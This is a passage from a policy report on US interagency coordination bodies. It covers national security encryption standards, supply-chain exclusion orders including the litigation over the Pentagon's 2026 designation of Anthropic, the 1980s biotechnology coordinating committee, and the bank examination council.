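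The committee's one large weakness was in checking compliance. Agencies had to follow the rules, but neither the committee nor the NSA could examine another agency's facilities unless the head of that agency approved.

### One standard, from drafting to compliance

The committee's encryption rule, CNSS Policy 15, illustrates how a standard reaches an agency. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two agencies need compatible methods to exchange secret messages, and a weak method at one can expose the other's secrets. In January 2022, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) set a timetable for updating the rule.

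The NSA had 30 days to review the policy and send the committee any changes to the list of approved encryption algorithms. By day 90, the committee had to decide which of its encryption rules to update first and set a schedule of no more than six months for reissuing them. Agencies had 180 days, until mid-July 2022, to identify every system whose encryption did not meet the requirements and report it to the National Manager, along with a date for replacing the encryption. Biden wanted them to plan for algorithms that could withstand attack by future quantum computers, which may be able to break some of the methods in use today.

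New systems had to comply from the start. Biden prohibited agencies from authorizing any new national security system that lacked approved encryption.

An agency head could grant an exception only for systems whose connection to the US government was secret, software bought solely for security research, or systems that supported military, intelligence or sensitive law enforcement work. For the last group, the agency head also had to find the rule impracticable or harmful to national security. For every exception, the agency head had to explain the decision to the National Manager, describe what would happen if someone broke into the system, and attest that the agency had done or would do everything practicable to reduce the risk. If the National Manager was not satisfied, the dispute went to the secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

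This was a comply-or-explain rule, and the explanations went to the National Manager, who could not overrule an agency head but had the expertise to recognize a weak explanation and could take it to two of the most powerful officials in the government.

The NSA also had a practical advantage that the CIO Council never had, because it controls something other agencies badly need. It produces keys and codes and approves the equipment that uses them. An agency that wants to exchange classified messages with the military needs compatible equipment, so it probably has a strong reason to follow the encryption rule even if nobody checks.

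### The power to give orders

In the same memorandum, Biden let the National Manager issue emergency directives alone when a threat was substantial. For other risks, the National Manager could issue binding operational directives in coordination with the secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Either kind could require an agency head to take "any lawful action" on a system, such as installing a fix or disconnecting it from a network. Biden modeled these directives on those that CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, already issued, according to Nextgov's *NSA to get binding operational directive authority under new cyber policy* (2022).

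On paper, agencies had always been required to follow the committee's rules, but before 2022 the NSA could not order an agency to make a specific repair. CISA could order a civilian department to fix a flaw in its ordinary email system, but the NSA had no comparable power over the same department's classified network. SC Media's *NSA gains new cybersecurity authorities over national security systems* traces the idea of giving the NSA this power to a September 2021 House report on the annual defense bill, in which members contrasted the NSA's position with that of a military headquarters that already had legal powers over the Defense Department's networks.

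Some of Biden's other instructions suggest that the older rules had fallen short. He gave agencies 180 days to protect their national security systems with encryption and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. He also gave them 90 days to list those systems, more than 30 years after Bush had made them responsible for keeping the systems secure. But this evidence is indirect, because Biden was extending measures he had ordered for civilian systems in May 2021, and some agencies may already have adopted them.

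### The committee takes over the directives

President Trump rescinded NSD-42 and NSM-8 on June 12, 2026, and replaced them with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (White House, 2026). He kept the committee but made it much smaller and gave it most of the power that Biden had given the National Manager.

| | Bush, 1990 | Biden, 2022 | Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's membership | 21 voting members | No change | Four members |
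| Committee's powers | Sets rules that agencies must implement | No change | Sets rules and can order an agency to act on a specific system |
| National Manager's powers | Approves standards and reviews budgets | Can also issue emergency and binding operational directives | Keeps emergency directives but loses binding operational ones |

The committee's four members are the Defense Department's CIO, the intelligence agencies' CIO, the Federal CIO and the NSA's deputy National Manager. A National Security Council staff member chairs the committee. Agencies "shall comply" with all of its directives and standards, and the committee's members are to use their existing legal powers to hold agencies accountable.

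This arrangement gives the Federal CIO much more power than the CIO Council does. On behalf of OMB, the Federal CIO oversees compliance with the committee's rules at civilian agencies outside the intelligence community. The NSA can lend staff to the Federal CIO's office and assess the agencies' systems for it.

A committee of four can probably decide faster than one of 21. But State, Treasury and Energy, which had votes in 1990, now have to follow rules they don't vote on, although the committee can bring in advisers. If a new rule would make those departments' older equipment unusable, the committee may hear about it late.

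Trump's memorandum also suggests that agencies had not fully complied with Biden's order to keep an inventory of their national security systems. Trump repeated the requirement four years later and told the committee to set up a working group to sort out which civilian systems belong on the lists. There would be little need for the group if agencies had settled that question in 2022.

The committee had until about September 10, 2026, to review all its existing policies and then 90 more days to rescind or update the outdated ones, so it should finish by about December 9.

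Despite its power, the committee has operated under presidential directives for 36 years. Presidents of both parties kept it because they wanted someone to do the work. OMB similarly kept the CDO Council after its statutory authority expired.

### From a warning to an exclusion order

Congress created the Federal Acquisition Security Council in December 2018 through the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, part of the SECURE Technology Act. Congress was concerned about the supply chain, the companies whose products and components end up in government systems. A supplier, or a foreign government with power over it, could hide a flaw in a product and use it to spy on an agency or shut down its systems.

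The process starts when an agency gives the council worrying information about a supplier. A senior OMB official chairs the council, whose members come from OMB, GSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Justice departments. They assess the risk and whether a milder measure would be enough. If not, the council can recommend an exclusion order, which stops agencies from buying a company's products, or a removal order, which makes them remove products they already have. The council then sends the company a confidential notice, and the company has 30 days to argue against the recommendation.

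The council cannot issue the order itself. It sends its recommendations to the secretary of homeland security, the secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence, any of whom can adopt them (Morgan Lewis, *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order*, 2025). The secretary of homeland security decides for most civilian agencies, and the secretary of defense decides for the Defense Department's own systems and most other national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies and for systems holding sensitive compartmented information, a tightly restricted class of intelligence. An order binds the agencies it covers, and the company can challenge it in court.

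The council therefore shares in the power, because these three officials can issue this kind of order only on its recommendation. The company and the courts can examine its reasoning.

### The first order

On the council's recommendation, the Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order against Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and data protection software. The order excluded Acronis from all purchases by the intelligence agencies and required the removal of its products from their systems and from systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, according to a law firm's alert, *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* (2025).

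Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) dates the order to September 15, 2025, while Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) dates it to September 18. Morgan Lewis resolves most of the discrepancy by reporting that the order took effect on July 11, has no end date, and appeared on the government's contracting website on September 18. The order was therefore in force for about ten weeks before contractors could look it up on that site.

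The order also barred contractors from supplying Acronis products, under new or modified contracts, to the agencies it covered or to any other agency that had adopted it. A civilian agency that had not adopted the order could still buy Acronis software for its ordinary systems.

More than six years passed between the act and this order, and much of the delay came from the contract rules. An order has little effect on contractors until their contracts require them to check for orders and obey them. The clauses that require this took effect only in December 2023, according to the National Law Review's *Order Up* (2025).

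That leaves another year and a half to explain, and part of the reason may be that Congress had already dealt with the most obvious targets. Before creating the council, it had banned software from the Russian company Kaspersky and equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE by name. The process is also demanding. Officials from seven agencies have to agree that a company is dangerous, tell the company as much as they safely can about why, and be ready to defend the decision in court. An intelligence agency may prefer to quietly stop buying a product rather than share how it learned about a flaw in it.

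These explanations suggest that the council's low output results partly from its safeguards. They don't show that it issued too few orders, because nobody outside the council knows how many dangerous suppliers it considered.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded a much better-known company, Anthropic, and did not need the council to do so. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In June 2025 GSA and the Defense Department authorized Claude under FedRAMP for the most sensitive unclassified work. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

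Secretary Hegseth met the company on February 24, 2026, and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defense, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation there about an hour later. Agencies acted at once, faster than the CIO Council ever got them to move on anything. GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, the personnel office blocked it, and by the end of the following week it was gone from the Treasury's systems.

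The Pentagon relied on two laws, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and applies only to the Defense Department. The second is the 2018 act that created the council, but the Pentagon used a separate section of it that lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases.

| | Council's route | One agency's route | Pentagon's older route |
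|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2018 act, council section | 2018 act, section 4713 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 |
| Who decides | Homeland Security, Defense or the Director of National Intelligence | Head of the agency | Secretary of defense or of a military department |
| Council recommendation required? | Yes | No | No |
| Known target | Acronis, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit set out the steps for the agency's route to excluding a company. The agency head must notify the company and let it respond, though in an emergency this can happen after the exclusion. The agency head must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These steps do not include getting a recommendation from the council.

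The Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition and its CIO jointly recommended the designation under the 2010 law. They attached a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own path for appeals. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the 2010 law. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found the designation illegal, holding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

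The ruling drew on facts the government had not disputed. Anthropic could not change a model or shut it down once it had been delivered to the Pentagon's systems. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the department was free to choose another vendor but could not impose such broad penalties.

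A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for its decision. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas, which left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. According to Lin, however, Anthropic had confirmed before the designation that it did not object to that use.

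The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the 2018 act refers to "any person" and adds a broader verb, "manipulate". The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, without requiring bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the act for people who use deception to subvert a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that, on the majority's reading, a contractor could become a risk simply by enforcing contract terms that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson's argument does not depend on CCIA's view of the case.

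The wording does not fully explain the conflict, because the courts also drew different conclusions about the government's motive from largely the same events. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

Commentators were divided on the exclusion too. One writer in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, thought that Claude raised concerns about relying on a vendor but that the designation exceeded what the law allowed. After the appeals ruling, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that Congress's wording indicated a narrower kind of threat than the dictionary definition the court used.

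On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so. The full court had overturned rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

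The council would probably have slowed the decision on Anthropic and improved the written reasons for it, but it is hard to imagine the council refusing. Its members would have had to put a case together and hear Anthropic's reply before anyone acted. Some might have objected, since parts of the government still wanted the company's technology. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, OMB was preparing for agencies to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and the NSA was already deploying it. But the council's members work for agency heads who answer to the president, and Trump had already announced the ban.

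### Borrowed powers and hidden results

Both councils have force because their members bring powers of their own. The NSA controls codes and keys, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run networks and sign contracts, and OMB has the budget. The FedRAMP Board has a similar arrangement with GSA. The drawback, as the Anthropic case shows, is that a lead agency that can act alone may bypass the council when it wants a quick decision, and the council's safeguards then have no effect.

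It is difficult to judge how well either council works because much of the evidence is secret. Even the committee's founding document, NSD-42, was secret at first. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, requested it in September 1990. In April 1992 the National Security Council released part of the text but withheld about two paragraphs and the document's format, because it thought revealing the format could damage national security.

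Biden's 2022 memorandum allowed agencies to classify their reports on weak encryption as high as top secret and to let only named individuals see reports of break-ins. This secrecy has good reasons, since a list of poorly protected military systems would help an attacker. But it also means that an agency that missed every deadline would face no public embarrassment, which was the main pressure that the Y2K rankings and the FITARA scorecard put on agencies.

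Supply chain decisions can be just as hard to see. Inside Government Contracts called the Acronis order the first "public" one, which leaves open the possibility of earlier, unannounced orders. The order's entry on the contracting website has fields for the company's name, the agency, the dates and the type of exclusion, but none specifically for the evidence. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, reports that the Pentagon does not have to disclose which companies it has designated under the 2010 law. The forum found no public record of any designation before Anthropic's.

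Outsiders know a great deal about the Anthropic exclusion only because the president and the secretary announced it on social media and the company sued, which made the four-page memorandum and the emails public. A smaller supplier that could not afford to sue might have lost its government business without any public record.

The committee could make its results easier to judge by publishing the share of national security systems with approved encryption, much as OMB published Y2K percentages. The total would not tell an attacker which systems to try. Trump told the National Manager to develop government-wide measures of how well agencies defend these systems, but he did not ask the committee to publish the encryption share.

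## Two councils of regulators: biotechnology and banking

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because it was Anthropic's customer. Regulators' power over firms instead comes from statutes and applies whether or not a firm sells to the government. Two older councils tried to get several regulators to use that power in the same way. The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee worked on genetically engineered organisms from 1985 until about 1990. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council has worked on bank examinations since 1979.

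### Dividing up biotechnology

By the early 1980s, scientists could move genes from one organism to another, and companies wanted to test the modified organisms outdoors. Engineered microbes caused the most worry because some might multiply and spread after release. No statute dealt specifically with engineered organisms, and several agencies had a claim to regulate them.

In 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group of agencies, which concluded that existing laws would mostly be enough to regulate biotechnology. The group thought those laws could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than new legislation could. A single new law would also have been hard to design, because engineered products ranged from drugs to bacteria that break down waste, and different agencies already regulated different uses.

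The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the resulting plan, the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, in June 1986, after President Reagan approved it. The framework assigned each product to an agency according to its use. When two agencies had a claim to the same product, it usually named one as the lead. Proposals to oversee AI through existing regulators take much the same approach.

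| Product | Main agency | Others that might be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | None |
| Food | FDA | Agriculture Department, for meat and poultry |
| Plants and animals | Agriculture Department | FDA, if people would eat them |
| Microbes used as pesticides | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Agriculture Department, if the microbe could harm plants or animals |
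| Microbes for other uses, such as breaking down waste | Usually EPA | Agriculture Department, for the same reason |

The administration also proposed a board inside the Department of Health and Human Services to keep the agencies' science consistent. According to the Pink Sheet's *Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee Established*, critics complained that it would compete with an expert committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and might seem biased toward the department. In October 1985 the administration set up the Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee under the White House science office instead. Its members were senior officials from Health and Human Services, Agriculture, EPA and the National Science Foundation.

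The agencies kept their powers to approve products and issue regulations, but each committee member had signed an unusual agreement to abide by the committee's recommendations, according to *Regulating Science*, a law review article (Fogleman 1987). Members of the CIO Council made no such promise. But the biotechnology agencies had to apply different statutes, which the agreement could not change.

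### Which organisms needed review

The committee's main early task was to define which organisms the agencies should review. Without a common definition, EPA might review a microbe that the Agriculture Department would have exempted.

The committee settled on two groups. The first was "intergeneric" organisms, those deliberately made by combining genetic material from different genera (groups of related species). Because the genetic material came from fairly distant relatives, these organisms might have new combinations of traits. The second was pathogens, microbes that can cause disease, including microbes engineered with genetic material from a pathogen.

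If a company gave a harmless soil bacterium a gene from a different genus so that it would break down spilled oil, the bacterium would be intergeneric, and the company would have to notify EPA before selling it. If the gene came from the same genus and neither organism was a pathogen, EPA wanted only a short report. The definition of "intergeneric" also left out certain well-understood stretches of DNA that turn genes on or off without producing anything themselves. A company using that exception had to document the exact sequence.

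EPA and the Agriculture Department used the definitions to decide how closely to review microbes, while the FDA treated them only as factors to consider. The committee had not yet agreed on what counted as a "release into the environment", so the agencies kept somewhat different definitions of that term.

### The committee rejects a rule built on its own definition

EPA needed a formal regulation to fully implement its part of the framework. It planned to use the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which requires companies to notify EPA before they make a "new" chemical. EPA counted microbes as chemicals under the act, and in 1986 it decided that intergeneric microbes were new.

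EPA spent about two years drafting the regulation and sent it to OMB and the committee in May 1988. Although the committee had written the definition on which the rule was based, it objected that requiring notice for every intergeneric microbe would cover more products than the risk justified, according to GAO's *Delays in and Status of EPA's Efforts to Issue a TSCA Regulation* (1992).

EPA replied that the act required notice when a substance was new, whether or not it was dangerous. Officials also said nobody could predict which combinations of traits would be risky. EPA expected most microbes to pass its first screening without further questions, letting it concentrate on the few that might do harm. It made this argument in a revised draft in September 1988, but the committee still thought the rule depended too much on how a company had made the microbe and too little on risk.

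Both sides had a point. A test based on genera would flag a harmless microbe because of where its genes came from. But EPA needed information about microbes to sort them by risk, and the notices would provide it. The committee's position was weaker in that it never told EPA how to write a rule based on risk. An agency choosing which AI systems to test faces a similar problem. A simple rule based on the type of system will include some harmless ones, and a rule based on danger requires the agency to know which systems are dangerous before it tests them.

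EPA could not get OMB's support, so its administrator withdrew the draft in February 1989 and asked the public about the rule's scope. The comments were mixed. The committee then asked a working group to propose a solution, and in November it offered four options. The full committee couldn't agree on which to recommend, so its chair sent the options to the White House science office, which passed them to a new and more powerful council.

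### How the committee ended

The committee's position had been insecure for some time. Its charter required William Graham, the president's science adviser, to renew it by the end of October 1987. Baskin's *Graham Shakes Up U.S. Biotech Panel* reported that Graham had suspended the committee and wanted to replace it with a group more directly under the adviser's control. Graham also forced out the committee's chair, David Kingsbury of the National Science Foundation. The Scientist's *White House Forms Life Sciences Panel* reported that the committee survived with NIH director James Wyngaarden as chair, alongside a new panel with a broader remit.

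The committee also had outside critics. Mervis's *Critics Rip U.S. Biotechnology Panel* describes a report that accused it of encroaching on other agencies' authority and hiding its work from the public. In 1989 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which studies how agencies make decisions, recommended that the committee concentrate on finding facts and exchanging information, and that OMB work with it to set uniform policy. ACUS also urged the committee to open its meetings and keep minutes.

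In December 1989 the White House moved the committee's policy oversight to the Council on Competitiveness, and GAO dates the committee's end to around the same time. President George H. W. Bush had created the council in March 1989 to reduce the burden of regulation. Vice President Quayle chaired it, and its members included the OMB director, the attorney general and the treasury secretary.

The new council had much more power, but it did not give EPA a stable standard. Its biotechnology working group drew up principles in July 1990 that covered all organisms with "deliberately modified hereditary traits", though agencies could exclude some that were known to be safe. EPA rewrote its draft to match. Then the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Exercise of Federal Oversight Within Scope of Statutory Authority* (1992) dropped that definition. Agencies were to oversee a product only when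 evidence showed that releasing it posed an unreasonable risk.

In 1992 EPA officials did not know whether their latest draft would satisfy the White House. GAO tried to find out, but the Council on Competitiveness refused its requests for interviews and documents, according to GAO's *Biotechnology Regulation* (1992). GAO obtained most of the documents elsewhere and reconstructed most of the history, but without the interviews it could not judge how likely the White House was to accept the draft.

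EPA issued the final rule, *Microbial Products of Biotechnology*, in April 1997, nearly 11 years after the framework. The rule again defines new microbes as those that combine genetic material from different genera, but it partly meets the committee's earlier objection by reducing the burden on the products EPA thought safest. If a company uses a microbe from an approved list, keeps it contained and adds only well-understood DNA, it can notify EPA ten days before starting production. Otherwise it usually has to give 90 days' notice.

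This definition is the committee's clearest influence, since it became law more than seven years after the committee disbanded. But the committee also helped delay it. Representatives of three biotechnology trade associations told GAO that uncertainty about the rule was discouraging investment. They had an interest in saying so, and GAO did not estimate the cost. EPA also kept working in the meantime, requiring companies from 1986 to notify it of new microbes they intended to sell and relying on voluntary compliance for most of its other policies.

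### Gaps and overlaps in the framework

The division of work among the agencies long outlasted the committee, but it had problems from the start. Fogleman pointed out that Congress had not designed any of the laws for biotechnology. The plant pest law, for instance, applied only to organisms that harmed plants, so the Agriculture Department could not use it against an engineered organism that was dangerous in some other way.

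Other products had too many regulators. While NIH's expert committee was reviewing an experiment by the company Agracetus, the company also submitted it to the Agriculture Department, hoping for a faster answer. Agracetus wanted to plant engineered tobacco in mid-May, and a delay could make it miss a whole growing season. A common definition would not have prevented the second submission, because the company was choosing between reviewers.

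The framework's legal status also made it hard to challenge. An advocacy group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued over the framework's scientific basis and the way the government had adopted it. A federal court dismissed the case in December 1986, ruling that the group had no standing because the framework was not a regulation.

Under President Obama, the White House's *Improving Transparency and Ensuring Continued Safety in Biotechnology* described the system as effective at protecting health and the environment, but acknowledged that the three agencies' many rules and guidance documents could be hard for the public to understand. Because the White House was assessing its own agencies, the admission is more informative than the praise. The White House asked the agencies to clarify their roles, prepare for future products and commission an outside analysis of what those products might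 be. Its proposed update kept the same three agencies.

### A council for bank examiners

Several federal agencies supervise American banks, and a bank's regulator depends mainly on the type of bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks, for example, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the state-chartered banks between them. Each sends examiners to check whether its banks are sound and obey the law. Congress worried that the regulators might compete to be lenient, because a bank can sometimes change regulators by changing its charter.

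The agencies had tried to coordinate voluntarily since 1952. After two large banks failed in the 1970s, GAO recommended a stronger arrangement. The regulators set up a staff committee in March 1977, and it soon produced agreements on a common system for rating banks and common training for examiners in consumer law. In November 1978, Congress created the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council by statute, and the council began work the following March.

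The U.S. Code's *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council* (2016) gives the council two different powers over its members:

- It sets uniform principles, standards and report forms for examining banks, which the agencies must apply.
- It makes recommendations on other supervisory matters. An agency that finds one unacceptable must send the council its reasons in writing, by a date the council chooses.

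The council also designs the reports that banks file and runs schools for examiners. Its members include a governor of the Federal Reserve and the heads of four agencies, one of which, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, joined under a 2010 law. The chair of a committee of state regulators has also had a seat since 2006. The council rotates its chair every two years, and the agencies share its costs. Before Congress passed the law, the head of GAO had wanted the council to have its own appropriation because the agencies might not fund it adequately.

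Unlike the biotechnology committee, the council therefore has binding authority over its members on examination standards, but it cannot enforce those standards. It has no authority to issue regulations or monitor whether its members follow its guidance, according to the Treasury, FDIC and Federal Reserve Inspectors General's *Joint Evaluation of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council* (2002). Congress gave it access to all of its members' records, but in 2002 it had only 15 staff, nine of whom worked on training.

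### From the council to the bank examiner

The council's early standard for electronic payments shows how its decisions reach a bank. In 1978 Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to protect people who moved money by terminal, telephone or computer, and the Federal Reserve wrote the detailed regulation. The five agencies on the council then had to check whether their banks complied, and each could have designed its own test.

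The council instead approved one list of eight examination procedures and a checklist, both binding on all five agencies. An examiner from any of the agencies would review a bank's policies, customer agreements, account statements, internal controls and complaints. The council had no contact with the bank. If the examiner found violations, the examiner's own agency was responsible for dealing with them.

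GAO interviewed agency officials and checked agency records to see whether the agencies had carried out the council's decisions. It also looked at regional operations in New York, Chicago and Atlanta, as far as it could. GAO's *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council Has Made Limited Progress* (1984) found that the agencies had adopted most of the decisions and that the regional offices were generally following them. This evidence is better than what exists for the CIO Council because GAO looked beyond headquarters for changes in what officials did.

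The council later produced a cybersecurity assessment tool, which it retired in 2025, and a handbook for examining banks' computer systems. Its Year 2000 work is a better test of its influence on technology. It published guidelines on testing systems, planning for failures and warning customers. Officials told the inspectors general that the Year 2000 work was one of the council's main successes, and one said that bank regulators had raised the problem before other industries did. A council member attributed the success to a known deadline, a small group and a shared view of the problem. OMB had cited the same fixed deadline to argue that the lessons of Y2K would not apply widely.

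Council guidance can have more force with a bank than its legal status suggests. The council cannot regulate banks, but the examiners who use its checklists work for agencies that can. A bank that wants a good rating may therefore treat the guidance as binding, even though it never went through the public process that a regulation requires. One agency official also saw little distinction between the council and the agencies, describing the choice of which should issue guidance as simply a difference in the letterhead.

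The case for such guidance is that banks learn in advance what examiners will look for, and can more easily prepare for one set of questions than for five. Banking trade associations told the inspectors general that a coordinated approach probably produced the best results, but they also wanted a say earlier in the process. One representative said there was no formal way to communicate with the council, and several asked it to publish an annual list of its projects.

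### Comply or explain in practice

The duty to give written reasons got a real test in the council's first four years. Through 1982 it made 28 recommendations under that part of the law, three of them to Congress. At least one agency rejected six of the other 25. GAO recorded their reasons:

| Recommendation | Who refused | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratings for compliance with consumer laws | Federal Home Loan Bank Board | No "legitimate need", and a major administrative burden |
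| Common ratings for lending in local communities | Federal Home Loan Bank Board | Would not have improved its work and did not fit its procedures |
| Two policies on enforcing fair-lending laws | Federal Home Loan Bank Board refused both, and the FDIC refused one | The board said its own policy met the same aims. The FDIC found the procedures "unduly detailed" |
| Common definition of bank capital | FDIC | Counting some debt as capital would hide the need for shareholders' money |
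| Accrual accounting in banks' own books | Federal Reserve | Small banks should be able to choose a cheaper method |

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised savings and loan associations, refused four of the six recommendations, and most of its explanations amounted to saying that it preferred its existing system. These satisfied the law, which does not define a good reason. The agency sent them to a council that it sat on and that could not overrule it. Under President Biden's encryption rule, by contrast, the National Manager could take a weak explanation to the secretary of defense.

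The FDIC's refusal over capital was more substantial. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to pay. In November 1981 the council voted two to one, with two agencies abstaining, to let banks count some long-term debt as capital. The FDIC objected that a bank has to repay debt, so debt cannot absorb losses while the bank stays in business. The disagreement was about how safe banks would be, and a written dissent recorded it.

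Despite the FDIC's dissent, the Comptroller and the Federal Reserve used the definition to write joint guidelines, which they revised together in 1983. This gave two of the three bank regulators a common standard, but GAO considered it a failure because the council was supposed to produce one for all three. If the council had required consensus, the FDIC could have blocked the definition, much as disagreement left the biotechnology committee with four options and no recommendation.

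Agencies accepted 19 of the 25 recommendations addressed to them under comply or explain, a better record than these refusals suggest. But some were minor, such as eliminating a report that nobody used, and the council may have avoided proposals it expected a member to reject.

Legal force also mattered less than whether the members wanted a standard. The agencies did not consider the council's 13 decisions on bank reporting mandatory, yet the three bank regulators carried out all of them. These included a major revision of the quarterly report on each bank's condition and income, despite opposition from some banks. All three regulators used the data to monitor banks from a distance, so each had its own reason to want better reports.

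### Where agreement stopped

The council used its binding power to set mandatory standards in only 11 of its first 91 decisions. In nine of those 11, Congress had recently passed another law that gave all the agencies nearly the same duty, so the council was filling in details that its members had to work out anyway. The electronic payments checklist was one of the nine.

It failed at the harder task of making examinations uniform. A study it began soon after its creation found large differences among the agencies. The FDIC usually arrived at banks without warning, while the Comptroller announced its visits. The Comptroller gave examiners detailed instructions and chose loans to check by statistical sampling, whereas the FDIC left much more to its examiners' judgment.

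In February 1982 the council recommended common objectives for 30 areas of an examination, with wording that let agencies depart from them when appropriate. The Comptroller changed nothing, because its own objectives were almost the same. The FDIC did not issue the objectives, and the Home Loan Bank Board took no action. An attempt to agree on how to examine loans ended in disputes, and the council dropped the project that April.

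Participants blamed turf battles, poor cooperation and tight budgets during a period of trouble for the industry. GAO concluded that Congress might have to merge some of the agencies if it wanted uniform examinations. Four of the five agencies broadly agreed that the council was not meeting its goals. The fifth, the National Credit Union Administration, replied that nobody had shown that uniform examinations improved supervision. GAO acknowledged that it had not studied this.

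Officials made a similar argument 20 years later. Several told the inspectors general that a uniform examination report was neither feasible nor necessary, because the agencies already used the same ratings and data. One said that banks had benefited from the agencies' different approaches, since the agencies learned from each other. This defense of variety is reasonable, but it came from officials whose agencies would have had to change. None of them thought that banks switched regulators to get lenient treatment, though regulators would be unlikely to say they had attracted banks that way.

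### Eight years for one rule

By 2002 the most common complaint was that the council took too long. In 1993 it had started work on a rule for how much capital banks should hold when they sell their loans but remain responsible for some of the losses. The agencies issued the final rule in November 2001.

First National Bank of Keystone failed in 1999 and Superior Bank in 2001, while the work was under way. Both held large amounts of "residual interests", the risky portions that a bank keeps after selling a pool of loans. At a Senate hearing on Superior, the committee chairman asked why the rule was taking so long.

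The agencies only began discussing residual interests in mid to late 1999, so the eight years overstate the delay on that danger. An earlier rule could not have helped Keystone much unless the regulators had seen the problem sooner. It might have limited the losses at Superior, but the inspectors general did not try to estimate that.

Officials defended the council by saying that the market kept changing while they wrote the rule. The agencies published several proposals, and each was out of date by the time comments arrived. One official thought the regulators would have had the same trouble without the council. The agencies finished the rule after the council's members told their staff to stop listing specific products and write broader principles, which would not go out of date so quickly. AI products change at least as fast, so a detailed list of risky features would probably go out of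 date too.

The inspectors general concluded that the council was accomplishing its mission but could do so more effectively. They relied heavily on interviews with officials of the agencies they audited, so their evidence is weaker than GAO's field checks. Some of the interviews were still frankly critical, and one council member called the council extraordinarily unwieldy and said it was failing to coordinate the agencies.

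### Why common standards lasted in banking

The obvious difference between the two councils is that the bank council has a statute behind it, so only Congress can abolish it. A new science adviser suspended the biotechnology committee two years after its creation, and the White House gave its work to another council two years after that. But the statute doesn't explain the bank regulators' agreement on a common rating system, which their staff committee reached in 1977 and 1978, before the law took effect. The regulators had a strong incentive to agree, since Congress was already considering bills to impose a council on them.

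A better explanation is that the bank regulators all examined financial institutions, needed much the same data, and often had identical duties from Congress. The biotechnology agencies applied different legal tests. EPA had to ask whether a substance was new, while the Agriculture Department had to ask whether an organism was a pest. A definition that helped one agency could be useless or far too broad for the other.

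EPA also had to get its rule through OMB review, which gave the committee's members a second chance to oppose it. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC are independent regulators, and their rules did not go through that review. When the FDIC disagreed about capital, it could refuse to take part, but it could not ask the White House to stop the Federal Reserve.

The bank council's success also depended on what it asked of its members. They accepted common forms, ratings and checklists but refused to give up their own methods of examining banks. The biotechnology committee also had less difficulty writing a definition than it did when EPA tried to enforce one.

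## The Chief AI Officers Council, 2024 to 2026

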